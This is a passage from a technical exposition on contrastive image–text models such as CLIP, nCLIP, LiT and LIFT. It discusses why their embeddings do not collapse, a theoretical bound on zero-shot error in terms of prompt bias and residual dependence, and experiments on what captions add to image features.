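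The team trained nCLIP and CLIP with the same encoders on 35 million pairs. Zero-shot accuracy averaged over 27 datasets was 32.7% for nCLIP and 40.3% for CLIP. On ImageNet, they scored 37.0% and 45.7%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so explicit mutual labelling is enough to produce a working zero-shot classifier. The gap between the models came largely from fine distinctions. They were about equal on everyday objects and scenes, but nCLIP scored 14.6% on pet breeds, compared with CLIP's 54.7%. nCLIP's first choice of caption for photographs in the Flickr30K collection was correct 26% of the time, compared with 74% for CLIP.

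A linear probe on nCLIP's image encoder nevertheless scored 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.4% for CLIP's, although CLIP's probe was slightly better on average across the 27 datasets. So nCLIP's image features carried nearly as much information about classes as CLIP's, and its main weakness was connecting them to text. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model with both losses. Its zero-shot average was 43.6%, higher than with either loss alone, so mutual labels and mismatched pairs seem to provide partly different information.

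### Why the labels do not collapse

Because the labels are themselves being learned, if images and texts only had to agree, both encoders could map every input to one point and agree perfectly while learning nothing. De Sa recognised in 1994 that two networks that always give the same answer never disagree, so the aim had to be a non-trivial minimum of disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found that without the two extra terms, nCLIP tended to collapse to the same uniform distribution for every input.

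Mismatched pairs rule out the solution in which CLIP gives every input the same embedding. The loss would be as high as for encoders that had learned nothing. The gradient would be zero, but the solution is unstable. If the image and text embeddings of each pair shift slightly together, in a different direction for each pair, the true pairs become more similar than the mismatched ones and the loss falls.

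Embeddings can also collapse in a less obvious way, by differing along only one direction. Ren and Li (2023), in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*, studied this in a mathematical model where each input is a mixture of hidden features, such as the presence of particular objects, plus noise. Both encoders are linear, and a normalisation step keeps their outputs from shrinking to zero. They proved that training on true pairs alone can bring images and texts into agreement while the embeddings reflect little more than the single strongest feature. Such a model might register whether a picture contains a dog and almost ignore everything else. When mismatched pairs are included, training recovers all the shared features at similar strength. The proof covers linear encoders and a two-stage temperature schedule that CLIP does not use, but it shows that mismatched pairs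 can do more than prevent total collapse.

CLIP uses the rest of the batch to prevent collapse, but this can be done in other ways. nCLIP uses extra terms, and LeVLJEPA uses a term that spreads out the embeddings. The objection therefore shows that mutual labelling needs something to keep the outputs varied.

### Whether this is ordinary supervision

A critic could accept all of this and still call CLIP a supervised classifier with noisy labels, because people wrote the captions and chose which pictures to put them beside. Researchers have never agreed on a name for this kind of training. Radford and colleagues list four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text, which described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The group prefers "natural language supervision", and so counts the text as a form of supervision.

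The critic is right on this point, as the formula for the best score shows. If someone shuffled the captions at random among the images, the dataset would still contain the same images and sentences, but $p(x,t)$ would equal $p(x)p(t)$ for every image and text. The best score would then be constant, and CLIP would have nothing to learn. "Without labelled examples" is true of the tasks on which researchers test CLIP, but CLIP still relied on human guidance to learn its concepts.

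CLIP's labels change during training, as do the weight vectors in an ordinary classifier, which starts with a random vector for each class and adjusts it using images of that class. But CLIP computes its vectors from words, so what it learns from captions about brown bears and polar dog sleds also affects the vector for "polar bear".

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments comes close to isolating this difference. They trained CLIP on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled photographs, after removing the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet test. The captions were only class names placed in templates, so they gave the model the same information as ordinary class labels. The model still reached 26.5% zero-shot accuracy on the 1,000 removed classes. Some of them have close relatives among the training classes, which must have helped, but an ordinary classifier trained on the same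 photographs and labels would have had no output for any of them.

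## When a caption can stand in for a label

The captions in Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet-21K experiment were as good as labels, but captions on the web often leave out the class. If a photograph of a terrier comes with the text "best day ever", nothing in the pair links the picture to the word "terrier". How well captions can replace labels therefore depends on how much information they contain about the classes a user later asks for.

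Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, express this dependence as a bound. They treat zero-shot classification as two steps, from image to caption and from caption to label, and compare it with a classifier that predicts the label directly from the image.

### Two routes from image to label

Let $x$ be an image, $t$ a caption and $c$ a class. The direct predictor is $P(c \mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ in the test data has label $c$. A flexible enough classifier would learn this probability from unlimited labelled images. Choosing the class with the highest $P(c \mid x)$ gives the fewest possible errors.

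The indirect predictor needs no labelled images. It combines $Q(t \mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ comes with caption $t$ in the training data, with $\rho(c \mid t)$, the probability of class $c$ given text $t$ under the user's choice of prompts:

$$\eta_\rho(c \mid x) = \sum_t Q(t \mid x)\, \rho(c \mid t)$$

Test images usually have no captions. Mehta and Harchaoui assume that each one has an unobserved caption, which relates to the image as captions did in training, so that $P(t \mid x) = Q(t \mid x)$. Images, captions and labels then have a joint distribution $P$, and the direct predictor is an average over captions:

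$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(c \mid t, x)$$

This step is the tower property of conditional expectation. Now suppose that image and label are independent given the caption. For someone who has read the caption, looking at the picture as well doesn't change the odds of any label, so $P(c \mid t, x) = P(c \mid t)$ and

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(c \mid t)$$

If the prompts are also correct, meaning that $\rho(c \mid t) = P(c \mid t)$, this is the indirect predictor. Under these conditions, a perfectly trained zero-shot classifier is as good as the best classifier that could be trained on labelled images.

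CLIP does not sum over all possible captions, but its procedure is closely related. By the definition of conditional probability, $Q(t \mid x)$ equals $Q(t)$ times the ratio $R(x,t) = Q(x,t)/(Q(x)Q(t))$, whose logarithm is the score that contrastive training aims for. If the prompts taken together have the same distribution as the training captions, the indirect predictor becomes

$$\eta_\rho(c \mid x) = \sum_t \rho(c, t)\, R(x, t)$$

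With equal weight on every class, this ranks classes by the average ratio of their prompts. CLIP instead averages the prompts' embeddings. Since its similarities follow the logarithm of the ratio, its ranking corresponds to a geometric mean of the ratios rather than an arithmetic one. The two rankings agree when each class has a single prompt but can differ when there are several, so the theory describes a classifier similar to CLIP's but not identical to it.

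### What the indirect route costs

Mehta and Harchaoui's main theorem limits the average squared gap between the two predictors. For a single class $c$, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\big(\eta_\rho(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x)\big)^2\right] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\big(\rho(c \mid t) - P(c \mid t)\big)^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[I(t)\right]$$

The first term on the right is prompt bias, the error from using the prompts' probabilities in place of the true ones. The second is residual dependence, the error from ignoring the image once the caption is known. The proof follows the two steps of the route.

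Residual dependence measures how much an image still tells about the label once its caption is known. For a caption $t$, it compares the true joint probabilities of images and labels with those they would have if they were independent:

$$I(t) = \sum_{x,\,c'} P(x \mid t)\, P(c' \mid t) \left( \frac{P(x, c' \mid t)}{P(x \mid t)\, P(c' \mid t)} - 1 \right)^2$$

The sum runs over all labels $c'$. It is zero if the picture adds nothing to the caption. It is $K - 1$ if there are $K$ equally common classes, the picture always shows the class, and the caption contains no information about it.

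Residual dependence varies with the task as well as the captions. The caption "A bird at our feeder" is enough to determine the class if the classes are birds and dogs, but if they are species of finch, the class has to be determined from the picture alone. The same training data can therefore be adequate for one classifier and inadequate for another. Prompts do not appear in the formula for residual dependence, so changing them cannot reduce it.

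Prompt bias arises when prompts relate to classes differently than real captions do. Suppose a user writes "a crane" as the prompt for the bird, but 70% of the test images that would have this caption show construction machines. The prompts assign the bird a probability of 1 given this caption, but the true probability is 0.3. The squared difference is 0.49, weighted by how often the caption occurs. Better prompts can remove this error without further training.

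### Red cars and blue cars

A small example shows how the terms work. Cars are red or blue with equal probability, and the task is to identify the colour. Every photograph shows the colour clearly. A caption mentions it with probability $q$, as in "a red car", and is otherwise just "a car". The prompts have the same distribution as real captions, so there is no prompt bias.

For a photograph of a red car, the direct predictor gives red a probability of 1. The indirect predictor has to average over the captions the photograph might have had. With probability $q$ the caption is "a red car", which settles the matter, and with probability $1 - q$ it is "a car", which leaves the odds even:

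$$\eta_\rho(\text{red} \mid x) = q \cdot 1 + (1 - q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1 + q}{2}$$

Residual dependence is $1 - q$. Given the caption "a red car", image and label are both settled, so $I(t) = 0$. Given "a car", each label has a probability of one half, while the photograph determines it completely. The fraction in the formula for $I(t)$ is 2 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, so $I(t) = 1$. This caption occurs with probability $1 - q$. (Mehta and Harchaoui mention labels that the image fully determines as a case their conditions exclude. That is a problem for continuous labels, but with two labels the quantity is well defined.)

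The indirect predictor gives blue a probability of $(1 - q)/2$ for the same photograph, so red leads by exactly $q$. With unlimited data, the classifier chooses the right colour for every car as long as $q$ is above zero, even if only one caption in a million mentions colour. At $q = 0$ both colours score one half, and the captions contain nothing from which to learn the difference. (A real model might still transfer "red" from captions about apples or dresses, which the example leaves out.)

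So independence of image and label given the caption is sufficient for a good zero-shot classifier, but far from necessary. When half the captions omit the colour, the true squared gap is $(1-q)^2/4$, or about 0.06, whereas the theorem allows a gap of up to 1. Accurate classification is an even weaker requirement, because it depends only on ranking the labels correctly.

Mehta and Harchaoui also use the squared gaps to bound classification error. The indirect classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most twice the square root of the sum of these gaps over all classes. For the cars at $q = 0.5$, the bound allows up to 71 percentage points of extra error, but the actual excess is zero. With 1,000 classes and no prompt bias, the bound gives no information unless residual dependence is below about 1 in 8,000. The bound is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for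 predicting CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

The margin of $q$ also depends on the prompts. Prompts that follow the distribution of real captions include many copies of "a car", which count equally for both colours. A user would more likely write only "a red car" and "a blue car". For a photograph of a red car, the ideal ratio $R$ is 2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, whatever the value of $q$. Explicit prompts can restore a wide margin in an ideal model, but they cannot help if the model never learned to connect the colour words with the colours.

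### Why rarely mentioned details fail in practice

One obstacle is that learning such details barely lowers the training loss. In a large batch, an encoder that detects a car's colour can rule out about half of the competing car captions that mention a colour, but this helps only when the true caption mentions one too. If a fraction $q$ of car captions mention colour, the loss falls by an average of $q \log 2$ per car photograph. At $q = 0.01$ the reduction is 0.007, compared with 4.6 for learning to recognise dogs in the earlier example. A network with limited capacity and training time can lower its loss much faster by learning something else.

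Noise makes the evidence itself unreliable. Suppose that another 10% of car captions contain a colour word that has nothing to do with the paint, such as part of a team's name, and that it is equally often "red" or "blue". Count each caption of a red car as +1 if it contains "red", −1 if it contains "blue" and 0 if it contains neither. The average is $q$, and with $n$ photographs its standard error is $\sqrt{(q + 0.1 - q^2)/n}$. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, $n$ must be at least

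$$\frac{4\,(q + 0.1 - q^2)}{q^2}$$

Six photographs are enough at $q = 0.5$, but it takes about 4,400 at $q = 0.01$ and about 400,000 at $q = 0.001$. CLIP's dataset averaged 800 pairs per search query, so for a subject of average frequency, a detail that appears in one caption in a hundred could easily be lost in the noise. Even these counts are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the model already represents colour and only has to attach a word to it, while a real encoder must find the right visual feature among many others.

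Mehta and Harchaoui's results on finite data suggest a similar dependence on $q$. They study two standard statistical methods, one that estimates the conditional average from $n$ image–text pairs and one that estimates the ratio $R$. For both, the part of the squared error due to limited pairs shrinks at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$, depending on how smooth the relationship is. A model that ignores colour and always answers "one half" differs from the indirect predictor by $q/2$, a squared error of only $q^2/4$, or 0.000025 at $q = 0.01$. To guarantee an improvement on this constant answer, the error must fall below $q^2/4$, so halving $q$ requires between 4 and 16 times as many pairs. These rates are for kernel methods rather than CLIP's networks, and they are upper limits on the error, so a particular model may need less data.

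In the same analysis, estimation becomes easier as images and captions become nearly independent, because the function to learn is then almost constant. A small estimation error can therefore occur simply because the captions contain little information about the images.

### Tests of the two terms

Mehta and Harchaoui tested residual dependence in a simulation where they could calculate both predictors. Random two-dimensional points stood in for images and captions, and there were two classes. A parameter $\theta$ controlled the relationship between them. At $\theta = 0$, image and caption were independent given the label, and the indirect predictor performed at chance. At $\theta = 1$, image and label were independent given the caption. The relationship between image and label was the same for every $\theta$, so the direct predictor's task did not change.

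They trained some small networks on 10,000 pairs with CLIP's loss and others with VICReg, which aligns true pairs and keeps the embeddings varied without using mismatched pairs. As $\theta$ rose and residual dependence fell, the accuracy of both kinds of network, and of the indirect predictor itself, approached that of the direct predictor. The theory thus describes how trained models behave, at least in a small and clean setting. But raising $\theta$ also strengthened the connection between images and captions, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of lower residual dependence from the effect of having more to learn from each pair.

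Mehta and Harchaoui tested prompt bias on ImageNet-Captions, a collection of labelled ImageNet photographs from Flickr with their original captions. This let them use real captions from each class as prompts. They created three tasks of 50 classes each and set aside 100 captions per class. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of some of these captions and compared the result with the average embedding of 18 standard templates. Both methods used the same images, labels and trained models, so any change in accuracy came from the prompts.

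With only a few captions per class, the templates did better than real captions. Real captions overtook them at about 10 per class and kept improving until about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a ResNet-50 trained on 15 million photographs from YFCC100M. This pattern fits the theory because a single real caption may be about someone's holiday, but the average of many reflects how people write about the class. A template adds the same words to every class name, so it misses what else people tend to mention beside pictures of that class.

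Two features of the experiment probably made the gain larger than most users could expect. Mehta and Harchaoui chose three weak models, with ImageNet accuracies between 28% and 34%, because weak models benefited more from better prompts than strong ones did. The ResNet-50 had learned from Flickr photographs, so the new prompts resembled its training captions. The method uses no labelled images, but it needs captions sorted by class, which are a form of labelled data. A task with 50 classes and 100 captions per class requires 5,000 of them.

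A language model can write class-specific prompts without such data. Mehta and Harchaoui generated 164,400 of them with a small Llama 3 model and tested them on five datasets. On textures, the generated prompts raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points for two of the models tested. On flowers, the single template "a photo of a {label}, a type of flower" often did better than the generated descriptions. Adding detail is therefore not enough to remove prompt bias. The text also has to relate to the class as real captions do, and a generated description of a flower may not resemble the captions people write for flower photographs.

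### What must be independent of what

Much earlier theory about contrastive learning assumed instead that the two members of a pair are independent given the label. This would mean that an image and its caption have nothing in common beyond the label, such as "cat". Mehta and Harchaoui reject this condition as unrealistic, since a caption may also mention the sofa, the owner or the weather. The condition also doesn't ensure that captions are useful. In the car example, the photograph and the caption are independent given the car's colour for every value of $q$, including zero, where the captions are useless.

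Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, replace the label with a shared feature. Their feature takes one of a finite number of values, such as a particular set of objects in the scene, and image and text are independent given that value. The classes are the values of the feature, and each prompt is a text drawn at random from those that accompany its value. They prove that if a model's contrastive loss is close enough to that of a good reference model, the right class is missing from its top $r$ answers with probability at most

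$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\log(1 + r)}$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is an upper bound on the model's average loss on the task of picking the right prompt from a set with one prompt per class. For the last step, if the right class is not in the top $r$, at least $r$ wrong prompts score at least as high as the right one, so the loss for that image is at least $\log(1 + r)$. If the average loss is small, this can happen for only a small fraction of images.

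Making $\varepsilon'$ small is difficult. Mehta and Harchaoui object that the bound grows with the batch size, that it may stay above zero even after perfect training on data that match the test, and that it does not explicitly depend on the quality of the prompts. CLIP's settings bear out the first two objections. One part of $\varepsilon'$ is $2N e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ multiplied by a factor of at least 2, where $N$ is the batch size, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\gamma$ is the margin in similarity between right and wrong pairs. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, a temperature of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, this part is about 6. That puts the bound on the top-1 error above 8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a margin of 0.2, this part would be only about 0.0004.

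Omitted details are a bigger problem for the proof, because the bound also contains a term proportional to $N\alpha/\tau$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that a pair misses the margin. The caption "a car" cannot fit red cars better than blue ones and also fit blue cars better than red ones, so if all cars of one colour look alike to the model, $\alpha$ is at least $1 - q$, the fraction of captions that omit the colour. At CLIP's batch size and temperature, the term is small only if that fraction is below roughly one in three million. The proof therefore covers cases where almost all captions reveal the class, although the car example shows that classification can succeed when far fewer do.

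The third objection needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues assume away most prompt problems by drawing each prompt from real texts for its class, but they also show that their guarantee extends to prompts whose distribution differs from that of the real texts by a limited amount.

Other analyses suggest that the growth with batch size comes from the method of proof. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), which describes a model trained with batches of 65,536, finds that larger batches narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Chen and colleagues reply that this result applies to infinitely large batches and a loss without the logarithm, though one constant in their own analysis also improves as batches grow. In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025), Lin and Mei derive a bound on the gap between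 training and new data for image-only contrastive learning. Their bound depends on the total number of examples rather than the batch size.

The most recent of these results are in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), which proves that more mismatched examples can improve learning and that, as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, the model's ability to rank relevant items above irrelevant ones approaches the best possible. This strengthens the theoretical support for the first step of the indirect route, from image to caption, but the step from caption to label still depends on what the captions contain.

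### Redundancy and sufficiency

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu's (2021) theory of multi-view redundancy compares classifiers trained with labels on top of contrastive features with an ideal classifier that sees both members of a pair, here the image and its caption. The trained classifiers do nearly as well as the ideal one if the image adds little about the label once the caption is known, and the caption adds little once the image is known. Zero-shot classification needs only the first condition, because Mehta and Harchaoui compare it with a classifier that sees the image alone.

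They also argue that both halves can hold exactly only if neither image nor caption reveals anything about the label. This is too strong, because if every caption mentions the car's colour, the photograph and the caption each reveal the colour completely, and neither adds anything to the other. The theorem behind their argument requires every combination of image and caption to be possible, but here a red car never has the caption "a blue car". Such combinations do occur when captions are noisy, and the objection then has more force.

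In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the classical statistical idea of sufficiency. A summary of some data is sufficient if it keeps everything the data reveal about the quantity of interest. For CLIP, the summary is the embedding of an image or caption, and the quantity of interest is the caption or image paired with it. They prove that encoders with nearly the lowest possible contrastive loss are approximately sufficient. They then derive how much data various tasks require, including zero-shot classification, in a model where images and text come from a shared hierarchy of hidden variables.

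Lin and Mei show that the shortfall can be measured as lost information, which is the mutual information between image and text minus that between the image's embedding and the text. For the cars, an encoder that ignores colour loses $q \log 2$. At $q = 0.01$ it is only 0.007 short of sufficiency, and at $q = 0$ it is sufficient, although it cannot tell a red car from a blue one. An encoder can thus keep all the information an image contains about its caption and still discard the label.

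Mehta and Harchaoui make the same point using their own bound. They call the work of Oko and colleagues complementary because it establishes what CLIP's objective learns, but they note that it assumes ideal prompts and test data, with prompt bias and residual dependence both equal to zero. The guarantee from Oko and colleagues therefore holds only when captions already contain what the task needs.

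### Where web data break the assumptions

The assumption that image and label are independent given the caption fails whenever the caption omits a visible detail needed for the task, and such omissions must be common on the web. Chen and colleagues' assumption of a shared feature is easier to defend, because a sufficiently detailed feature can account for almost any connection between image and text. But a more detailed feature has more possible values, and one constant in their bound grows as the rarest value becomes rarer. The task's classes must also match the feature's values, and nothing ensures that a benchmark's classes match the distinctions people make in captions.

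The assumption that $P(t \mid x) = Q(t \mid x)$ is mild for holiday photographs. It means little for images that rarely appear on the web with captions, such as the tissue scans on which CLIP did badly, because the training data contain almost no evidence of what their captions would be.

Mehta and Harchaoui account for this mismatch by adding a term for the difference between the test images and the training images. One version adds a penalty based on the total difference between the two distributions. This penalty is very large for any specialised benchmark. If the benchmark's kind of photograph makes up 1% of the training images, the difference is 1.98 out of a maximum of 2. Another version multiplies the estimation error by the largest ratio of any kind of image's frequency in the test to its frequency in training, which is about 100 in this example. (The printed lemma inverts this ratio.)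 Both versions imply that training coverage of the test images matters even when captions are perfect.

The car example also assumes that captions omit both colours equally often, but people tend to mention what they find unusual. Suppose half the captions of red cars include the word "red" and no caption includes "blue". Two thirds of the cars captioned "a car" are then blue, so the absence of a colour word is evidence that the car is blue. With prompts that follow the distribution of real captions, the indirect predictor gives red a probability of 2/3 for a red car and 1/3 for a blue one, and classifies both correctly. A user who writes "a blue car" as the prompt doesn't benefit from this, because no training caption paired those words with a picture.

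## What images contribute and what captions add

The calculation for rarely mentioned colours assumed that the model already represents colour and only has to attach a word to it. Whether this is realistic depends on how the model learns its image features. Zero-shot classification needs image features that separate the classes and a text vector for each class name that picks out the right features. CLIP learns both from the same image–caption pairs, so we cannot tell from its accuracy alone which of the two depended on captions. One view is that much of the structure is already in the images, and captions mainly select and name parts of it. The opposing view is that captions lead the image encoder to learn distinctions it would not have learned from images alone.

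### Structure before training

In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues looked for such structure in ImageNet's photographs before any training. They used WordNet's hierarchy, in which a labrador is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each concept, they averaged the embeddings of all its images and found the subtype whose average was least similar to the concept's own. The violation rate is the share of unrelated concepts that are at least as similar to the concept as this subtype. If 50 of 500 unrelated concepts resemble "dog" more than the least typical breed does, the rate for "dog" is 10%. (In practice the team used a percentile instead of the strict minimum, so that one odd subtype could not decide the score.)

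| Representation of the images | Violation rate | Rate with the hierarchy shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder (ViT-L/14) | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's trained CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The shuffled hierarchies provide a baseline, which is needed because the average for "dog" includes the photographs of every breed and so presumably resembles its subtypes even in a nonsensical hierarchy. Raw pixels still break the ordering only about half as often as their shuffled baseline, so photographs of related things look alike in a crude sense. Backgrounds may be part of the reason, since pictures of fish tend to be blue or green whatever the species, but where the ordering comes from remains unexplained. Passing the images through an untrained encoder leaves the ordering almost unchanged.

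In text, by contrast, nothing in the spelling of "labrador" connects it to "dog", and an untrained text encoder violates the ordering far more often than an untrained image encoder. The text encoder's violation rate becomes low only after training.

These are averages over hundreds of photographs, so their order doesn't mean that anyone could classify a single photograph from its pixels. The fall from 27.9% to 3.0% also happened during training with captions. The measurements show that the image encoder had a head start, but not how much of the later improvement came from captions.

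Nguyen and colleagues explain how the text encoder could acquire its ordering from the images. A photograph of a labrador may have "labrador", "dog" or "animal" in its caption. The images captioned "dog" therefore include labradors, corgis and other breeds, and their mean lies near the centre of all dog images. Training moves the text embedding for "dog" towards that mean and the embedding for "labrador" towards the mean of the labrador images, so the text embeddings end up arranged much like the image embeddings.

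They make this exact in the simplified case described earlier, where only the text vectors can change, with a strong penalty $\lambda$ on the size of those vectors. Suppose there are $N$ images and $M$ concepts, and $N_k$ images have concept $k$ as their caption. The best text vector for CLIP's loss is then approximately

$$a_k \approx \frac{N_k}{\lambda}\left(\bar{z}_k - \xi_k\, \bar{z}\right), \qquad \xi_k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{N}{2MN_k}$$

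where $\bar{z}_k$ is the mean embedding of the images captioned $k$ and $\bar{z}$ is the mean of all images. If every concept is equally common, $N_k = N/M$ and $\xi_k = 1$, so the vector for "dog" points from the average image towards the average dog image. For a concept with a tenth as many captions, $\xi_k$ is 5.5. Unless the mean of all images is close to zero, that vector mostly points away from the average image and reflects little about the concept itself.

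The theorem that follows shows that, for each concept, the share of unrelated concepts that violate the ordering in the text is at most the share that violate or nearly violate it in the images. The proof assumes that each caption covers its subtypes evenly and that the distortions are small. In synthetic tests, the ordering also carried over to the text under weaker penalties than the theorem requires.

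In this account, the ordering comes from the images, but captions determine which parts of it the text encoder can learn. When the team shuffled which broader terms went with which synthetic images, while keeping each term's frequency the same, violations rose substantially. Concepts that no caption mentions all receive the same text vector, however different their images are.

### Adding names to a finished image encoder

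If captions mainly name existing structure, a developer should be able to finish training the image encoder first and then use captions to train only the text encoder. In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Google locked the weights of a pretrained image encoder and trained a new text encoder with the contrastive loss on four billion image–text pairs. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 70.1%, compared with 57.2% when training could also change the pretrained image encoder and 50.6% when both encoders started from random weights.

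The locked model had less freedom to fit its training pairs, and its loss on them was higher than the unlocked model's. But its loss was lower on captions from COCO, which it had not trained on. Linear classifiers trained on a few labelled images also did worse with the unlocked encoders' features than with the locked encoder's. Training on web captions had made the unlocked encoders' features fit those captions better but less useful in general.

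The best LiT model reached 85.2%, well above the original CLIP's 76.2%. But its image encoder had been trained on JFT-3B, Google's collection of about three billion labelled images. The captions may have needed to add little more than names, but labels had shaped the encoder's features.

A smaller experiment in *LiT* included image encoders pretrained without labels. It compared encoders of the same design, with a text encoder trained for each on the 15 million Flickr photographs that Radford and colleagues had selected from YFCC100M. The encoders pretrained with MoCo-v3 and DINO, which learn from images alone, reached 55.4% and 55.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. An encoder pretrained with the labels of the larger ImageNet-21K collection reached 55.9%, so labels made almost no difference in that comparison. Pretraining with standard ImageNet labels raised accuracy to 64.3%, but that encoder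 was worse at finding the right caption for a COCO photograph, at 25.4% compared with 33.5% for MoCo-v3. The image-only encoders had an advantage because they had trained on ImageNet's photographs, without labels, and so had seen many examples of the classes in the test.

In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with more data and a stronger image-only model, Meta's DINOv2. DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs to different crops of the same picture and to predict the features of hidden patches. They trained text encoders for DINOv2 and three other image-only models, and a CLIP model from scratch in the same setup, with 50,000 updates per run.

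| Image encoder | Learned from captions | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Right COCO photograph found for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from scratch | Yes | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| MAE, frozen | No | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| I-JEPA, frozen | No | 67.7% | 20.1% |
| DINO, frozen | No | 71.3% | 26.5% |
| DINOv2, frozen | No | 78.8% | 30.2% |

The frozen encoders differ by more than 26 points on ImageNet, although their text encoders learned from the same captions. The image encoders also differ in size, but this doesn't explain the order, since I-JEPA's is the largest and DINO's the smallest. How well names work evidently depends heavily on the image features they are matched to. DINOv2's features, learned without captions, supported better classification than CLIP's.

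DINOv2's frozen features did worse at retrieval, which requires matching a whole sentence to a photograph. Jose and colleagues suspected that the frozen encoder could not adapt to the new image–text pairs, so they added two trainable transformer layers on top of it. In an improved version of their setup, these layers raised retrieval from 35.1% to 42.1%, while ImageNet accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.7%. DINOv2's existing features were enough for matching images to class names, but for matching them to whole sentences, training on captions had to change the image representation as well.

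Freezing the image side also weakened the text encoder. On tests that involve only text, such as grouping sentences by topic, it scored 4.2% lower on average than CLIP's text encoder, and removing the two trainable layers lowered its score by another 3.2%. This fits the idea that each encoder provides labels for the other, since the text encoder learned more when the image side could adapt to it.

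The final model, dino.txt, reached 81.4% on ImageNet after 19 hours on 128 graphics processors. CLIP took 110 hours on the same data to reach 79.0%. The 19 hours don't include training DINOv2, which anyone starting from scratch would also have to do.

### Freezing the text encoder

The opposite experiment fixes the text encoder and trains only the image encoder. Zhai and colleagues had tried locking a pretrained text encoder, with poor results. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders*, succeeded with a seven-billion-parameter language model already fine-tuned to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. They computed every caption's embedding in advance and trained an image encoder from random weights to match them. After 1.28 billion training examples, their system, LIFT, scored 58.3% on ImageNet, compared with 58.4% for a CLIP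 model with the same type of image encoder, data and training settings.

LIFT's text embeddings are never adjusted to match images, so their ordering must come from text. CLIP's text encoder starts without any ordering and may well acquire it from images, but LIFT shows that a text encoder can also learn a usable ordering from text alone, which limits what can be concluded from the asymmetry that Nguyen and colleagues found. LIFT's image encoder learned entirely from caption embeddings, though it presumably began with the same crude similarities as any untrained encoder. Zero-shot classification can therefore work with image features trained on captions from the start or without captions at all.

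Accuracy depended heavily on the fine-tuning. In shorter runs, two ordinary language models reached 12.5% and 23.8%, while three fine-tuned ones reached about 40%. LiT's pretrained text encoders had not been fine-tuned this way, which may explain why locking them worked badly.

LIFT's text embeddings are fixed, so it cannot collapse by mapping everything to one point, and Yang and colleagues could train it without mismatched pairs. Without them, the loss only pulls each image towards the embedding of its own caption, which uses captions very directly as labels. Accuracy was 26.8% with this loss and 45.5% with a contrastive loss after the same number of examples. Like nCLIP, LIFT could classify without mismatched pairs but did better with a contrastive loss.

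LIFT also provides evidence that captions affect image features, because its better text targets produced a more useful image encoder. On a test where the wrong caption differs from the right one by a single object, attribute or relation, LIFT scored 6.8 points higher than CLIP on average. Some of that gain must come from its better text encoder, which the test also uses, so the team connected each image encoder to the same separate language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. This setup did not use LIFT's text encoder, but LIFT's image encoder still did better than CLIP's on five of six benchmarks, scoring 57.8 against 53.3 on the English version of MMBench.

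The comparison is uneven because CLIP's text encoder had 63 million parameters and LIFT's had seven billion. Yang and colleagues also lacked the computing power to test larger training runs, and they note that joint training may scale better.

### Captions against altered copies of the image

The fairest way to test what captions add to the features is to replace them and keep the rest of the training the same. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method with nearly the same contrastive loss. CLIP pairs each photograph with its caption, while SimCLR pairs it with a randomly altered copy, which may be cropped, flipped, blurred or changed in colour.

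They trained both methods on the same images with the same type of image encoder, a ResNet-50, and tuned each method's settings separately. They also altered CLIP's images in all the ways SimCLR does, whereas CLIP normally uses only a random crop. Then they froze the image encoders, trained linear probes on 12 other datasets and averaged the accuracies. This test doesn't use class names, so it measures only the features. The methods still differed in that SimCLR processes both members of a pair with the same network, has a more complex final layer during training and compares each image with twice as many mismatched examples.

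The first training set was COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs. Crowd workers wrote five captions for each, with instructions to mention the important parts of the scene and avoid proper names. Mean transfer accuracy was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP with one fixed caption per image. When CLIP received one of the five captions at random each time, accuracy rose to 61.3%. A network trained on COCO's object labels reached 47.2%, so both kinds of contrastive training gave more transferable features than a small set of labels did.

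Even in CLIP, part of the supervision came from images. Its transfer accuracy fell by 10% when the usual random crop was the only alteration made to the training images. Flipping or recolouring a photograph while keeping its caption trains the encoder to treat both versions as a match for that caption, using information about images that no caption contains.

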